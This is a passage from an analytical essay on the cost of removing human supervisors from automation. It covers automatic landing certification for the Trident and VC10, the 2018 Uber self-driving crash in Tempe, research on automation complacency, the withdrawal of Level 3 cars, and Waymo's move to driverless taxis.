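An aircraft on the usual three-degree slope is about 1,900 feet from touchdown when it is 100 feet up. At 130 knots, it covers that distance in just under nine seconds. That gives the captain time to check that the aircraft is lined up with the runway and to climb away if it is not. *The Advance Towards Category Three Automatic Landings* (1971) explains that the Category II limit is 100 feet because the captain must see the runway from at least that height to monitor the rest of the landing.

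In Category III, the captain may see the runway too late to judge the landing. Regulators eventually approved a decision height of 12 feet for one British airliner, which leaves only a second or two before touchdown. Unlike Category II landings, which the captain supervises, the lowest Category III landings are therefore unsupervised, even though the captain is still at the controls.

### The Trident's ten years

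British European Airways (BEA) flew to many foggy cities and wanted its new jet, the Hawker Siddeley Trident, to land in almost any visibility. The FAST aviation museum and 50SKYSHADES's *Why there was more to the HS Trident* both date the first automatic landing on a scheduled passenger flight to 10 June 1965. But the notice *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965) describes an "Autoflare" landing, in which the autopilot controlled only the descent while the pilot kept the wings level and the aircraft lined up. Britain's Air Registration Board (ARB), which certified aircraft, had approved Autoflare landings a week earlier.

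*The first autoland in commercial service?* dates the Trident's first fully automatic touchdown with passengers to 16 May 1967, on a flight from Nice to Heathrow. A Pan American Boeing 727 had made one in New York that February.

The next table compares the Trident with the French Caravelle and the Vickers VC10, which the British long-haul airline BOAC flew. The Trident dates come from *Trident Autoland*, another thread on the same forum, and agree with Easson's.

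| Aircraft | Category II approval | Category IIIA approval | Category IIIB approval | Lowest decision height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trident | February 1968 | May 1972 | 1975 | 12 ft |
| Caravelle | September 1964 | March 1967 | None | 50 ft |
| VC10 | 1969 | None | None | 100 ft |

The Trident took four years to get from Category II to Category IIIA, and three more to reach IIIB, which lowered the required visibility from 200 metres to 75. The four years understate how long Category IIIA took to develop, because the Trident carried much of the necessary equipment from the start. BEA had ordered a system for blind landing in 1959, 13 years before the aircraft reached Category IIIA.

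### Why the Caravelle came first

The Caravelle's builder, Sud-Aviation, began test flights in 1962. Carpentier (2004), in *Un demi-siècle d’aéronautique en France*, dates the aircraft's Category III certification to 1965, while the forum chronology gives March 1967. The airline Air Inter apparently needed separate permission to use the system, which it received in late 1968. On 9 January 1969, it made eight automatic landings in Category IIIA fog. The Trident and the Boeing 727 had already made fully automatic landings with passengers in better weather, although Norden, in *Automatic Landings in Daily Operation*, calls the first of Air Inter's eight the first such landing.

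The Caravelle had only one autopilot. Carpentier describes a separate safety unit that monitored whether the aircraft stayed within a corridor around the correct path. If the aircraft left the corridor, an alarm signalled the crew to apply power and climb away. The captain also had to see the runway from 50 feet, a little over four seconds before touchdown. According to the forum chronology, the Caravelle was unusually easy to land because its wings carried a light load and it needed little change of attitude in the flare.

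Sud-Aviation therefore needed a system that could detect a fault and hand over to a crew who could still respond, not one that could complete the landing after a fault. The Trident's makers had to do without the crew's help for almost the whole landing. Both aircraft held a Category IIIA approval, but the Trident's decision height was 38 feet lower and its approval came about five years later. The Trident was also harder to land, so the crew's role probably explains only part of the delay.

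### One fatal accident in ten million landings

The ARB required an automatic landing system to cause fewer than one fatal accident in ten million landings. *The necessity for all weather operations* (1969), which reports an address given that year by BLEU's superintendent, O. B. St John, notes that this target was stricter than any level of safety yet achieved.

No programme came near the 30 million clean landings that the rule of three requires for this target. The next table applies the same rule to each programme's landings. The Caravelle count comes from *Trident Autoland*, and all the others come from Easson.

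| Programme | Automatic landings | Accident rate the count could rule out, if none was fatal |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU's test aircraft, to October 1958 | 2,000 | More than 1 in 670 |
| Caravelle, to early 1967 | 3,500 | More than 1 in 1,200 |
| VC10, to 1974 | 3,500 | More than 1 in 1,200 |
| Trident, to 1980 | 50,000 | More than 1 in 17,000 |
| Needed for the target | 30 million | More than 1 in 10 million |

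The Trident fleet took about 15 years to make its 50,000 automatic landings. At that pace, 30 million landings would have taken 9,000 years. Most of the 50,000 also came after the ARB had approved the aircraft to land in fog.

The count is also weaker evidence than it looks. Most of these landings took place in weather where the captain could see, so a landing may have ended safely because the captain stepped in. Engineers needed evidence about the machine alone, and they needed to learn far more from each landing than whether anybody died.

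### Three channels that vote, or two pairs that check themselves

Redundancy was the first substitute for testing. The Trident had three autopilot channels with no parts in common. If one channel's output differed from that of the other two, the system disconnected it and the remaining two finished the landing.

A simple calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose that a failure would be fatal only in the last 30 seconds of a landing in fog. A single channel that met the target would have to run for an average of 83,000 hours between failures, and a tester would need 250,000 hours without a failure to show that it did. With three channels, the landing is lost only if two fail within the same 30 seconds. If each has a probability p of failing in that time, the requirement is approximately:

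3p² = 1/10,000,000

This gives a p of about 1 in 5,500. Each channel then needs to average only 46 hours between failures, and about 140 hours of running without a failure are enough to show that it does. A real designer has to leave room for other causes of accidents, but because p is squared, giving equipment failures just a tenth of the allowance raises the required average only to 144 hours.

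BOAC and the electronics firm Elliott chose a different arrangement for the VC10, which Lumsden describes in *Autoland Development for the VC10*. The aircraft had two autopilots, each with a second channel to check its output. If an autopilot and its checking channel disagreed, that autopilot disengaged and the other took over. Lumsden says that duplication brought the required time between failures down to "practical levels". Elliott also expected two self-checking autopilots to be lighter and cheaper than three that voted, but there turned out to be little difference.

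Both designs depend on the channels failing independently. In the three-channel example, if one channel failure in 5,500 also disabled a second channel, these shared failures would use up the whole allowance. Elliott therefore gave the VC10's autopilots separate power supplies, control circuits and connections to the control surfaces.

Adding a second autopilot was not enough. When the first autopilot disconnected, the second was often slightly out of step with it. The aircraft lurched as control passed across, and the lurch made the second autopilot disconnect too. Engineers found the problem by running the system, and multiplying the two failure rates together would not have revealed it.

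Redundancy also caused false alarms. The channels never agree exactly, so the designer has to choose how large a disagreement counts as a fault. If the limit is too tight, healthy channels disconnect. Such a nuisance disconnect is an irritation when the captain can see the runway, but in thick fog it removes the autopilot when nothing else can land the aircraft. Both aircraft had this problem, and Easson reports that the Trident's makers eventually cured it with switches that allowed a controlled amount of slack.

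### Measuring every touchdown

Redundancy protects against broken equipment, but a working system can still land badly in a gust or on a distorted radio beam. To assess this risk, engineers could measure where and how hard the aircraft touched down, which gives much more information than recording whether it crashed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aircraft touches down on average 1,500 feet beyond the start of the runway, with a standard deviation of 250 feet. The start of the runway is then six standard deviations from the average touchdown point. If touchdown points follow a bell curve, the aircraft would land short about once in a billion landings. Two hundred landings are enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 10%, and even if the true figure were 10% higher, the aircraft would land short only about once in 40 million landings.

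The weakness is that two hundred landings would include hardly any beyond three standard deviations, so they cannot show that the bell curve still holds at six. The aircraft tested may also be unrepresentative. The VC10 programme made over 150 automatic touchdowns in its first phase and was going well until it tested a third aircraft, which floated too long in the flare and landed well down the runway. Elliott and the manufacturer had to reprogram the flare computer to allow for small aerodynamic differences between aircraft of the same type. BOAC needed the aircraft for its summer flights, so testing stopped until the following winter.

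Simulation filled some of the gaps. The VC10's engineers measured in a hangar how the aircraft responded to its controls, built those responses into a simulator, and simulated far more landings than they could afford to fly. They then checked the simulator's predictions against test flights, but the two matched only after the engineers improved their models of turbulence and of noise in the radio beam. They also landed the real aircraft in a 28-knot crosswind, beyond its approved limit of 25 knots.

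### Practising for fog in clear weather

The cheapest way to gain experience with automatic landing was to use it on scheduled flights, which the airlines were going to make anyway. According to *The necessity for all weather operations*, Tridents and VC10s landed automatically on these flights in good visibility so that the airlines could build up experience before using the system in fog. BOAC planned to submit its record of these landings to the Board of Trade, the government department that would decide whether the airline could operate in Category II weather. BEA's Tridents carried a flight data recorder, and *The Advance Towards Category Three Automatic Landings* describes its use in seeking clearance for Category III.

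On these flights, the captain could see the runway and take over, so a fault did little harm. The airline learned how often the system disconnected and how it behaved on different runways with ordinary crews and maintenance staff.

Landing in clear weather was a fair test of the equipment that would land the aircraft in fog, because the autopilot used radio signals and its own instruments, which work much the same in both conditions. Driving in clear weather is not a fair test of how a car that steers by camera will perform in fog, because fog obscures the camera's view.

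The airlines also introduced automation gradually. Mentour Pilot's *Blind Faith*, a popular history, says that people involved realised early that certifying the system down to touchdown would take too long to be feasible. BEA started with the flare alone, then added the rest of the landing, then lowered the visibility limit step by step. At each stage, the crew had already seen the equipment work in easier conditions.

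### What it cost, and why BOAC gave up

Easson writes that Category III took a "huge effort" from BEA, Hawker Siddeley, BLEU and Smiths, the firm that made the Trident's autopilot. Much of the cost went on equipment that a normal flight didn't need, as single-channel systems had been landing aircraft since 1950.

Airlines expected a good return from automatic landing because it would avoid cancelled and diverted flights. A reliable enough system might also let an aircraft carry less fuel to reach another airport. *The necessity for all weather operations* estimates that Concorde's payload would be about 6% of its total weight and its diversion fuel more than 10%, so even a small reduction in that fuel would have been valuable.

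BOAC intended to equip all 17 of its larger VC10s. In 1969, six were fully cleared for automatic landing in Category I weather and three had not been modified. The airline had trained or planned to train half its captains and all its co-pilots, and hoped for approval to use Category IIIA by January 1971. Its engineers were happy with the accuracy of the system, which kept the aircraft within inches of the intended path at 150 feet.

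The nuisance disconnects never became rare enough for Category III. Each attempted fix took many more flights to test because the fault appeared only occasionally. In 1973, BOAC's successor, British Airways, removed automatic landing from the VC10, giving up its Category II capability and returning to Category I. Lumsden thinks one of the main reasons was that many of the VC10's routes went to parts of Africa and Asia where fog was uncommon.

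The VC10 is good evidence that removing the supervisor is disproportionately expensive. It landed accurately and met the standard for Category II, but poor reliability kept it from going further. However, the Trident had the same kind of fault, and its makers fixed it with the backing of an airline that needed to land in fog every winter. BOAC might also have found a fix if it had had as much to gain.

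### Today's rules and the limits of the precedent

European rules still distinguish between a system that can hand over to the crew and one that must carry on alone. Under EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022), a fail-passive system may lose its ability to land automatically below the decision height no more than once in a thousand approaches. It must also switch itself off without upsetting the aircraft's path, so that the crew can take over. A fail-operational system must be able to continue after a first failure, and its complete loss near the ground must be "extremely remote", which in European certification generally means no more than about one in ten million per flight hour. The units differ, but removing the crew as the fallback tightens the requirement by a factor of very roughly 10,000. According to Airbus, it also lowers the visibility limit from 125 metres to 75.

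EASA accepts evidence that the Trident's engineers would recognise. A manufacturer analyses the possible failures, supports the analysis with simulation and test flights where necessary, and may need to add data from airline service. Neither EASA nor its American counterpart, the FAA, expects 30 million test landings. The FAA's guidance, *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, includes standard wind models for simulating landings.

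Other industries cannot simply copy this method. An automatic landing takes less than a minute and always ends on a runway that air traffic controllers have cleared. The autopilot follows a signal and never has to identify objects or predict what other drivers will do. Its dangerous failures in the 1960s were mostly failures of individual components, which seldom fail together and fail at rates engineers can measure. Three copies of the same program would all make the same mistake, so a majority vote among them would not correct it.

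Much of the safety also came from airports, which had to install more accurate radio beams and keep aircraft and vehicles from disturbing them. In January 1969, a minister told Parliament that three British airports should have suitable equipment that year for landings in 500 metres of visibility (Hansard, 1969). BOAC expected the shortage of ground equipment to delay Category III more than its aircraft or crews would. The Trident could land in thick fog only at airports with the beams, such as Heathrow.

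The crew also stayed aboard. Pilots still chose the airport, set up the approach, dealt with anything else that went wrong and taxied the aircraft after landing. EASA still requires that a pilot of ordinary skill be able to climb away safely by hand from any point down to touchdown if the automatic system fails. Automatic landing replaced the captain's visual judgment in the last few seconds of a flight, and airlines that now want to fly with fewer pilots would have to replace much more of the crew's work.

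## The human as back-up: the 2018 Uber crash and Level 3 cars

Trained pilots watch an automatic landing for less than a minute, but someone who supervises a self-driving car may watch it for hours while nothing goes wrong. The harm-rate model depends on how many of the machine's dangerous errors that person misses. A fatal crash in 2018 left an unusually complete record of one such miss because the car stored its software's output and a video of the person in the driver's seat.

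### Six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself around an 11.2-mile test loop. An operator employed by Uber sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

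The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The table combines the report's record of the software with its analysis of the operator's glances. Lidar sensors measure distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
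| 6 | 44 mph | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Lidar detects an "other" (unknown) object; software assumes it is stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Changes the classification to a stationary vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Predicts that the vehicle will continue along the next lane | Looking down |
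| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Changes the classification to a stationary bicycle, then to one moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Changes back to "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Classifies Herzberg as a bicycle in the car's path; withholds braking for one second | Looking down |
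| About 1 | 43 mph | Still withholding braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Disengages as the operator takes over | Steers left |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software could not predict where she was going. Every time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions. It then treated her as stationary or, once it had tracked her for a moment, as following the lane like a vehicle. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It could sometimes predict such a crossing from a person's speed, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one.

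Uber added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but the car gave no audible alert. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though braking hard would have softened the impact.

Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's self-driving system was driving the car. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, a car with the standard braking system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her path and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but in a track test with a dummy, the standard car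 also avoided the collision or slowed significantly.

These design choices were tolerable only if the operator was watching. In the harm-rate model, Uber accepted a higher uncorrected error rate because it counted on the operator having a low miss rate.

### From two operators to one

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time, but the operator had about one second. Her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the same stretch of road during the previous lap. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds.

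This gives a rough idea of her miss rate. If dangerous errors had occurred at random moments, about a third would have begun while she was looking down. She would have missed fewer than a third, because many of her glances were short enough to leave time to react, but probably far more than the one in 1,000 in the earlier invented example.

When the driver in the 2018 crash began training in 2017, Uber put two people in each car. The driver watched the road while a second person in the passenger seat used a laptop to follow the car's path and note unusual events. In September and October 2017, Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver. The company told the NTSB that this let it run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people in each car.

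If each person misses one error in ten, independently of the other, together they miss one in a hundred, so removing one of them raises harm tenfold. The real effect was probably smaller, since the second person also had a laptop to look at and the same uneventful road to watch. But that person would almost certainly have noticed a television show playing in the car, and the NTSB notes that having a second person there also reminds drivers of their responsibilities.

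Every car had an inward-facing camera that Uber could have used to check its operators' behaviour, but managers seldom reviewed the videos unless somebody had reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

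Uber's earlier record contained little warning of the crash. Since September 2016, its cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. The fleet had driven the Tempe loop about 50,000 times, a total of roughly 560,000 miles. By the rule of three, that distance without a death shows only that the death rate was below about one per 190,000 miles, which is around 500 times the human rate. Some of those miles were driven with two people in the car, so they were poor evidence of how safe it was with one.

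The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that alerted both the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also limited each person to four hours a shift in the driver's seat. The revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the time of the actual impact.

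### Why people stop watching

The operator broke Uber's rules by watching television at the wheel, but the NTSB also called the distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", which means paying too little attention to a machine because it seldom fails. It cites research dating back to 1982 that found people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. The NTSB had already named inattention and overreliance as causes of two crashes involving Tesla's supervised system.

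The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). *To automate or not to automate* (Young and Stanton, 2023) summarises her argument that designers automate whatever they can and leave the person with a patchwork of remaining tasks, including taking over when the machine fails. Another psychologist, James Reason, added in 1987 that people need practice to take over well, but the machine now does the work that would provide it. The person's attention therefore lapses within minutes, and their skill fades over months or years.

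In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, called a similar problem the "automation conundrum". She argued that as automation becomes more capable and reliable, its supervisors become less likely to know what is happening and to be able to take over. If so, the two factors in the harm-rate model are linked, because improving the machine makes the supervisor worse.

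*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments to look for this effect. It ranked the automation in each experiment by degree. A machine that chooses an action has a higher degree than one that only analyses information, and within each of these stages the degree rises as the machine does more of the work. The paper then compared people's performance in normal operation, their performance after the automation failed, their workload and their awareness of the situation.

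A higher degree of automation improved normal performance and reduced workload, but it also reduced operators' awareness and made performance worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that bigger trees fall harder.

The degree of automation is different from its reliability, so these experiments do not show how quickly a supervisor's miss rate rises as failures become rarer. The evidence from cars is also less clear-cut than the theory. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) cites some earlier studies in which partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable workload, and others in which the workload was similar to that of manual driving.

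Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) raised a stronger objection in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They tested the lumberjack effect in a complete simulator of a nuclear plant's control room, where experienced operators did realistic tasks, and the predicted trade-off did not appear. In an earlier response to the researcher David Kaber, they had argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. If they are right, experiments on simple tasks cannot predict what happens in a control room. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied to the nuclear study by defending the application of their own findings to complex real-world settings.

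The nuclear result is a good reason not to treat the lumberjack effect as a law, but one study that finds no effect cannot rule it out, especially as expert operators are scarce and such studies tend to be small. The laboratory experiments are probably the better guide for cars. Nuclear operators work in crews, follow procedures and rehearse failures in simulators, whereas the Uber operator was alone at night on a loop she had already driven 73 times with the software in control. This difference also suggests that supervisors can stay effective if they have colleagues, something to do and regular practice with failures.

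### A better machine with a worse supervisor

The harm-rate model shows how much a declining supervisor could matter. The first row of the table repeats the earlier invented example, and the other rows assume the developer has made the machine ten times better. The last column shows how much more the machine would have to improve to be as safe alone as it is with its supervisor.

| Machine and supervisor | Dangerous errors | Supervisor misses | Harm | Improvement needed to remove the supervisor |
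|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine and supervisor | 1 per 1,000 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per million miles | 1,000-fold |
| Better machine, same supervisor | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 10 million miles | 1,000-fold |
| Better machine, supervisor 5 times worse | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 in 200 | 1 per 2 million miles | 200-fold |
| Better machine, supervisor 20 times worse | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 in 50 | 1 per 500,000 miles | 50-fold |

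A better machine makes the car safer only if its errors fall by a larger factor than the share of them that the supervisor misses rises. If the machine makes a tenth as many errors, the car is only twice as safe when the supervisor becomes five times as likely to miss each one, and it is twice as dangerous when the supervisor becomes 20 times as likely to.

A large decline is plausible because a supervisor of a good machine gets little practice. A test driver who works 40 hours a week at an average of 25 mph covers 1,000 miles a week. If the machine makes one error per 1,000 miles, the driver encounters one a week. A tenfold improvement reduces that to one every ten weeks, and a second reduces it to one about every two years. Many drivers would leave the job before encountering an error.

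The last column also shows that a worse supervisor is easier to replace, which weakens the thesis that removing the supervisor is always very expensive. But a developer who sees only the combined rate of harm cannot tell how much harm the supervisor prevents. Uber's record of mostly minor crashes was consistent with good software, attentive operators or too few miles.

### Level 3 and the ten-second warning

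The driver of a Level 3 car may be watching a film when the car signals them to take over, and then needs time to find the pedals and understand what is happening on the road.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how quickly drivers take back control from an automated car. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, but the averages of individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers responded more slowly if they were holding a device or looking at something unrelated to driving, and the freedom to do these things is the main attraction of a Level 3 car. They responded faster in urgent situations.

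The average takeover time is of limited use to a designer, because the car must also cope with slow drivers. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency, and the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. A quick response may still be a poor one, because a driver can grab the wheel before understanding what is ahead.

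UN Regulation 157, which many countries use to approve Level 3 systems, requires a car to stop itself if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. The car must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins to stop. The regulation originally covered speeds of up to 60 km/h, and since 2023 has allowed up to 130 km/h. In ten seconds, a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h, and it must be able to drive itself safely over that whole distance.

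Uber's radar detected Herzberg only 5.6 seconds before impact. If the car had immediately asked a driver with an average response time to take over, that driver would have had 2.9 seconds left to understand the scene and stop, and stopping alone would have taken 2.1 seconds. A slower driver could not have stopped in time. Asking so early would also interrupt the driver for almost every uncertain object at the roadside.

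UN Regulation 157 therefore requires the car to respond to an imminent collision itself. The driver is a useful fallback for events the car can anticipate, such as the end of a motorway or a change in the weather, but a Level 3 car is already operating unsupervised when a pedestrian steps into the road.

This matches the earlier arithmetic, in which most of the cost came when the driver stopped watching. A developer moving from Level 2 to Level 3 has to replace the driver's emergency reactions, yet the customer still has to stay awake and within reach of the wheel. The developer can make this affordable by limiting the system to slow motorway traffic, where pedestrians are rare and stopping is comparatively safe.

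### What happened to the first Level 3 cars

Three carmakers put Level 3 systems on sale, all with narrow domains.

| Carmaker and system | Launch | Main limits | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | 2021 | Japan; congested traffic; 100 cars | Honda cancelled the models that were to spread Level 3 more widely |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | Germany 2022, US 2023 | Up to 95 km/h in Germany | Mercedes left it out of the 2026 S-Class |
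| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | 2024 | Germany; up to 60 km/h | BMW left it out of the 2026 version of the 7 Series |

Honda tested its system in 10 million simulated scenarios and over 800,000 miles of driving, according to The Drive. That is about 0.3% of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a car would need to drive to show that it matches human drivers' death rate. Honda limited the risk by selling only 100 cars, in one country, and by letting them drive themselves only in traffic jams. Honda said at the launch that when the driver had to take over, lights on the steering wheel, navigation screen and glovebox turned from blue to blinking orange.

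The Legend did not last long. A forum thread, *Honda Japan ending Legend production*, cites press reports that Honda would stop making it at the end of 2021 after selling only 216 in Japan the previous year. In January 2025, Honda (2025) announced plans to expand Level 3 rapidly through its new 0 Series of electric cars, but it cancelled those cars in March 2026. According to Top Gear's *Oh no, Honda has cancelled its wedgy 0 Series electric cars* (2026), Honda's reasons were American tariffs and a loss of competitiveness in Asia, so we can infer little about Level 3 from the cancellation.

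The German withdrawals are more informative. BMW launched Personal Pilot at €6,000. According to BMWBlog, its head of research and development, Joachim Post, told reporters in March 2026 that demand was too low for the system to be profitable. Post said BMW would return to higher levels of automation once it had a feasible business model. S&P Global (2026) says the German Level 3 systems disappointed customers because they had limited use and switched off regularly. The carmaker Stellantis had shelved its own Level 3 system in 2025.

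The price is easier to judge per hour of use. A commuter who spends 50 hours a year in suitable traffic and keeps the car for five years would pay €24 for each hour of not watching the road. If the system worked for only ten hours a year, the price would rise to €120 an hour, and interruptions would make those hours less useful. These hours are invented, but they show why a narrow domain makes Level 3 hard to sell.

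Mercedes-Benz paused its Level 3 system for similar reasons. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* lists rising costs, limited usability and changes among suppliers. Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* describes the withdrawal as temporary. The company told WardsAuto that it was working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h) and testing a Level 4 robotaxi in Abu Dhabi.

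Mercedes has meanwhile moved ahead with supervised systems. In *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*, DeMattia reported in November 2026 that one can drive from start to destination in cities, and another will drive hands-free on approved American highways at up to 85 mph from spring 2027. Drive Pilot never exceeded 95 km/h (59 mph) in Germany and did not handle city streets. The countries and dates differ, but the contrast suggests that a carmaker can offer much more when the driver still has to watch.

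By late 2026, Honda, Mercedes and BMW had all stopped selling their original Level 3 cars or had left the feature out of the updated models. None of them publicly blamed crashes or drivers who failed to take over. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that BMW had managed the handover problem without solving it. The commercial and technical explanations are compatible, because the restrictions that kept the systems safe also gave customers little reason to buy them. Carmakers may have restricted the systems further because they were uncertain about legal liability.

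### The cliff-edge proposal

Young and Stanton want carmakers to avoid the middle levels of automation. Their "cliff-edge" principle is to keep a person in active control until a machine can take over the whole task, then go straight to full automation. Until then, carmakers would use the same sensors to help people drive. Adaptive cruise control, for example, controls the car's distance from the vehicle ahead, but it could instead show the driver how quickly the gap is closing.

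The principle still allows automation of small tasks that people do without thinking or cannot do fast enough, such as keeping a skidding car stable. Emergency braking arguably belongs in this group. Volvo's standard system was designed to back up a human driver, and in the simulations it would have prevented the Tempe crash or made it much less severe. Uber reversed the roles and made a person the back-up for a machine. In the harm-rate model, it doesn't matter whether the person or the machine is the back-up, as long as their failure rates stay the same. In practice, a person's failure rate rises in the back-up role because people, unlike an emergency braking system, get bored.

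Young and Stanton acknowledge that waiting has a downside. Kalra and Groves calculated in 2017 that introducing automated cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. Young and Stanton reply that such estimates may leave out the harm from inattentive supervisors. This criticism is fair for Level 2 cars and perhaps Level 3, but it is weaker for cars that have no supervisor.

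Taken literally, the principle also sets an impossible standard. Young and Stanton ask for "perfect reliability", which no machine has and no test could prove. Automatic landing suggests that intermediate levels can work under the right conditions. In Category II weather, a trained crew with a clear decision height supervised the autopilot for a few seconds and had practised what to do if something looked wrong. Young and Stanton note that pilots are trained much more rigorously than drivers. A car owner lacks the crew's training and has to supervise for much longer.

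The cliff-edge would be more practical if applied one operating domain at a time. A company could sell a car that drives itself without supervision in one city and leaves all the driving to a person everywhere else, so customers would never have to supervise it. The company would still need evidence that the car could drive unsupervised, and much of that evidence comes from test drives in which a person watches the road for hours, as Uber's operator was supposed to do.

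## Waymo: from safety drivers to empty front seats

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. It has never sold a car that customers must supervise. Its own employees supervised the cars for 11 years before the company opened its driverless service to the public. Waymo also publishes how far its cars drive with nobody at the wheel, which its competitors do not, so outsiders can check much of what happened after it removed the safety drivers.

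### Eleven years with someone at the wheel

The programme began as a Google research project in 2009 and took the name Waymo in 2016. The dates and distances in the table come from Waymo (2017), Safe Home Alabama's *Waymo Launches Nation's First Commercial Self-Driving Taxi in Arizona*, Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020) and Pressman's *Google's Waymo Reaches 20 Million Miles of Autonomous Driving* (2020).

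| Date | Step | Road miles by then |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | First tests on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat, in part of the Phoenix area | 3.5 million |
| Late 2018 | Paid taxi service in Phoenix, with a safety driver in every car | 10 million |
| Summer 2019 | First rides without a safety driver, for a few hundred chosen customers | 10 to 20 million |
| October 2020 | Driverless rides for the general public in Phoenix | Over 20 million |

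Phoenix is a fairly good test of how much work it takes to remove the driver, because Waymo kept the streets the same and changed who was in the car. According to Technology Magazine's *Waymo opens driverless autonomous vehicles to Phoenix public*, the company had used the same 100-square-mile area since 2017. Waymo still took almost three years to get from the first empty driver's seat to a public service. New Atlas reports that early in 2020, only 5 to 10% of a selected group's rides were driverless. The cars already handled those streets under supervision, so if difficult streets had been the main obstacle, Waymo should have been able to remove the drivers sooner. Some of the delay came from building a business and from the pandemic, which interrupted the service.

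The road miles could not prove that the cars were safe. Even if nobody died in the first 20 million, the rule of three shows only that the death rate was below 15 per 100 million miles, a limit about 14 times the human rate. A safety driver was also on board for nearly all those miles, so they are weak evidence of how safely the car drives alone.

The cost of removing the driver is hard to isolate. Technology Magazine reports a $3 billion funding round in the months before the public launch, but that money paid for the whole programme. Permit counts show how few companies got this far. A California State Assembly paper counts 36 companies with permits to test with a driver and six that had received permits to test without one. Three had received permits to deploy driverless cars, and one of them, Cruise, later lost its permit. The largest drop is between testing with a driver and testing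 without one, though some of the 36 may never have planned to run robotaxis.

Waymo added later cities more quickly. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and began a limited service in Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). In September 2026, it announced three new cities at once, bringing the total to 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That October, it added nearly 250 square miles in five cities within one week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Much of the cost of removing the driver therefore seems to fall on the first city.

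Waymo also started in a comparatively easy city, Phoenix. On its online safety data hub, Waymo estimates that human drivers there are in 1.95 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 6.71 in San Francisco. This supports the rival view that the operating domain determines much of the cost, although even Phoenix took 11 years.

### What took the driver's place

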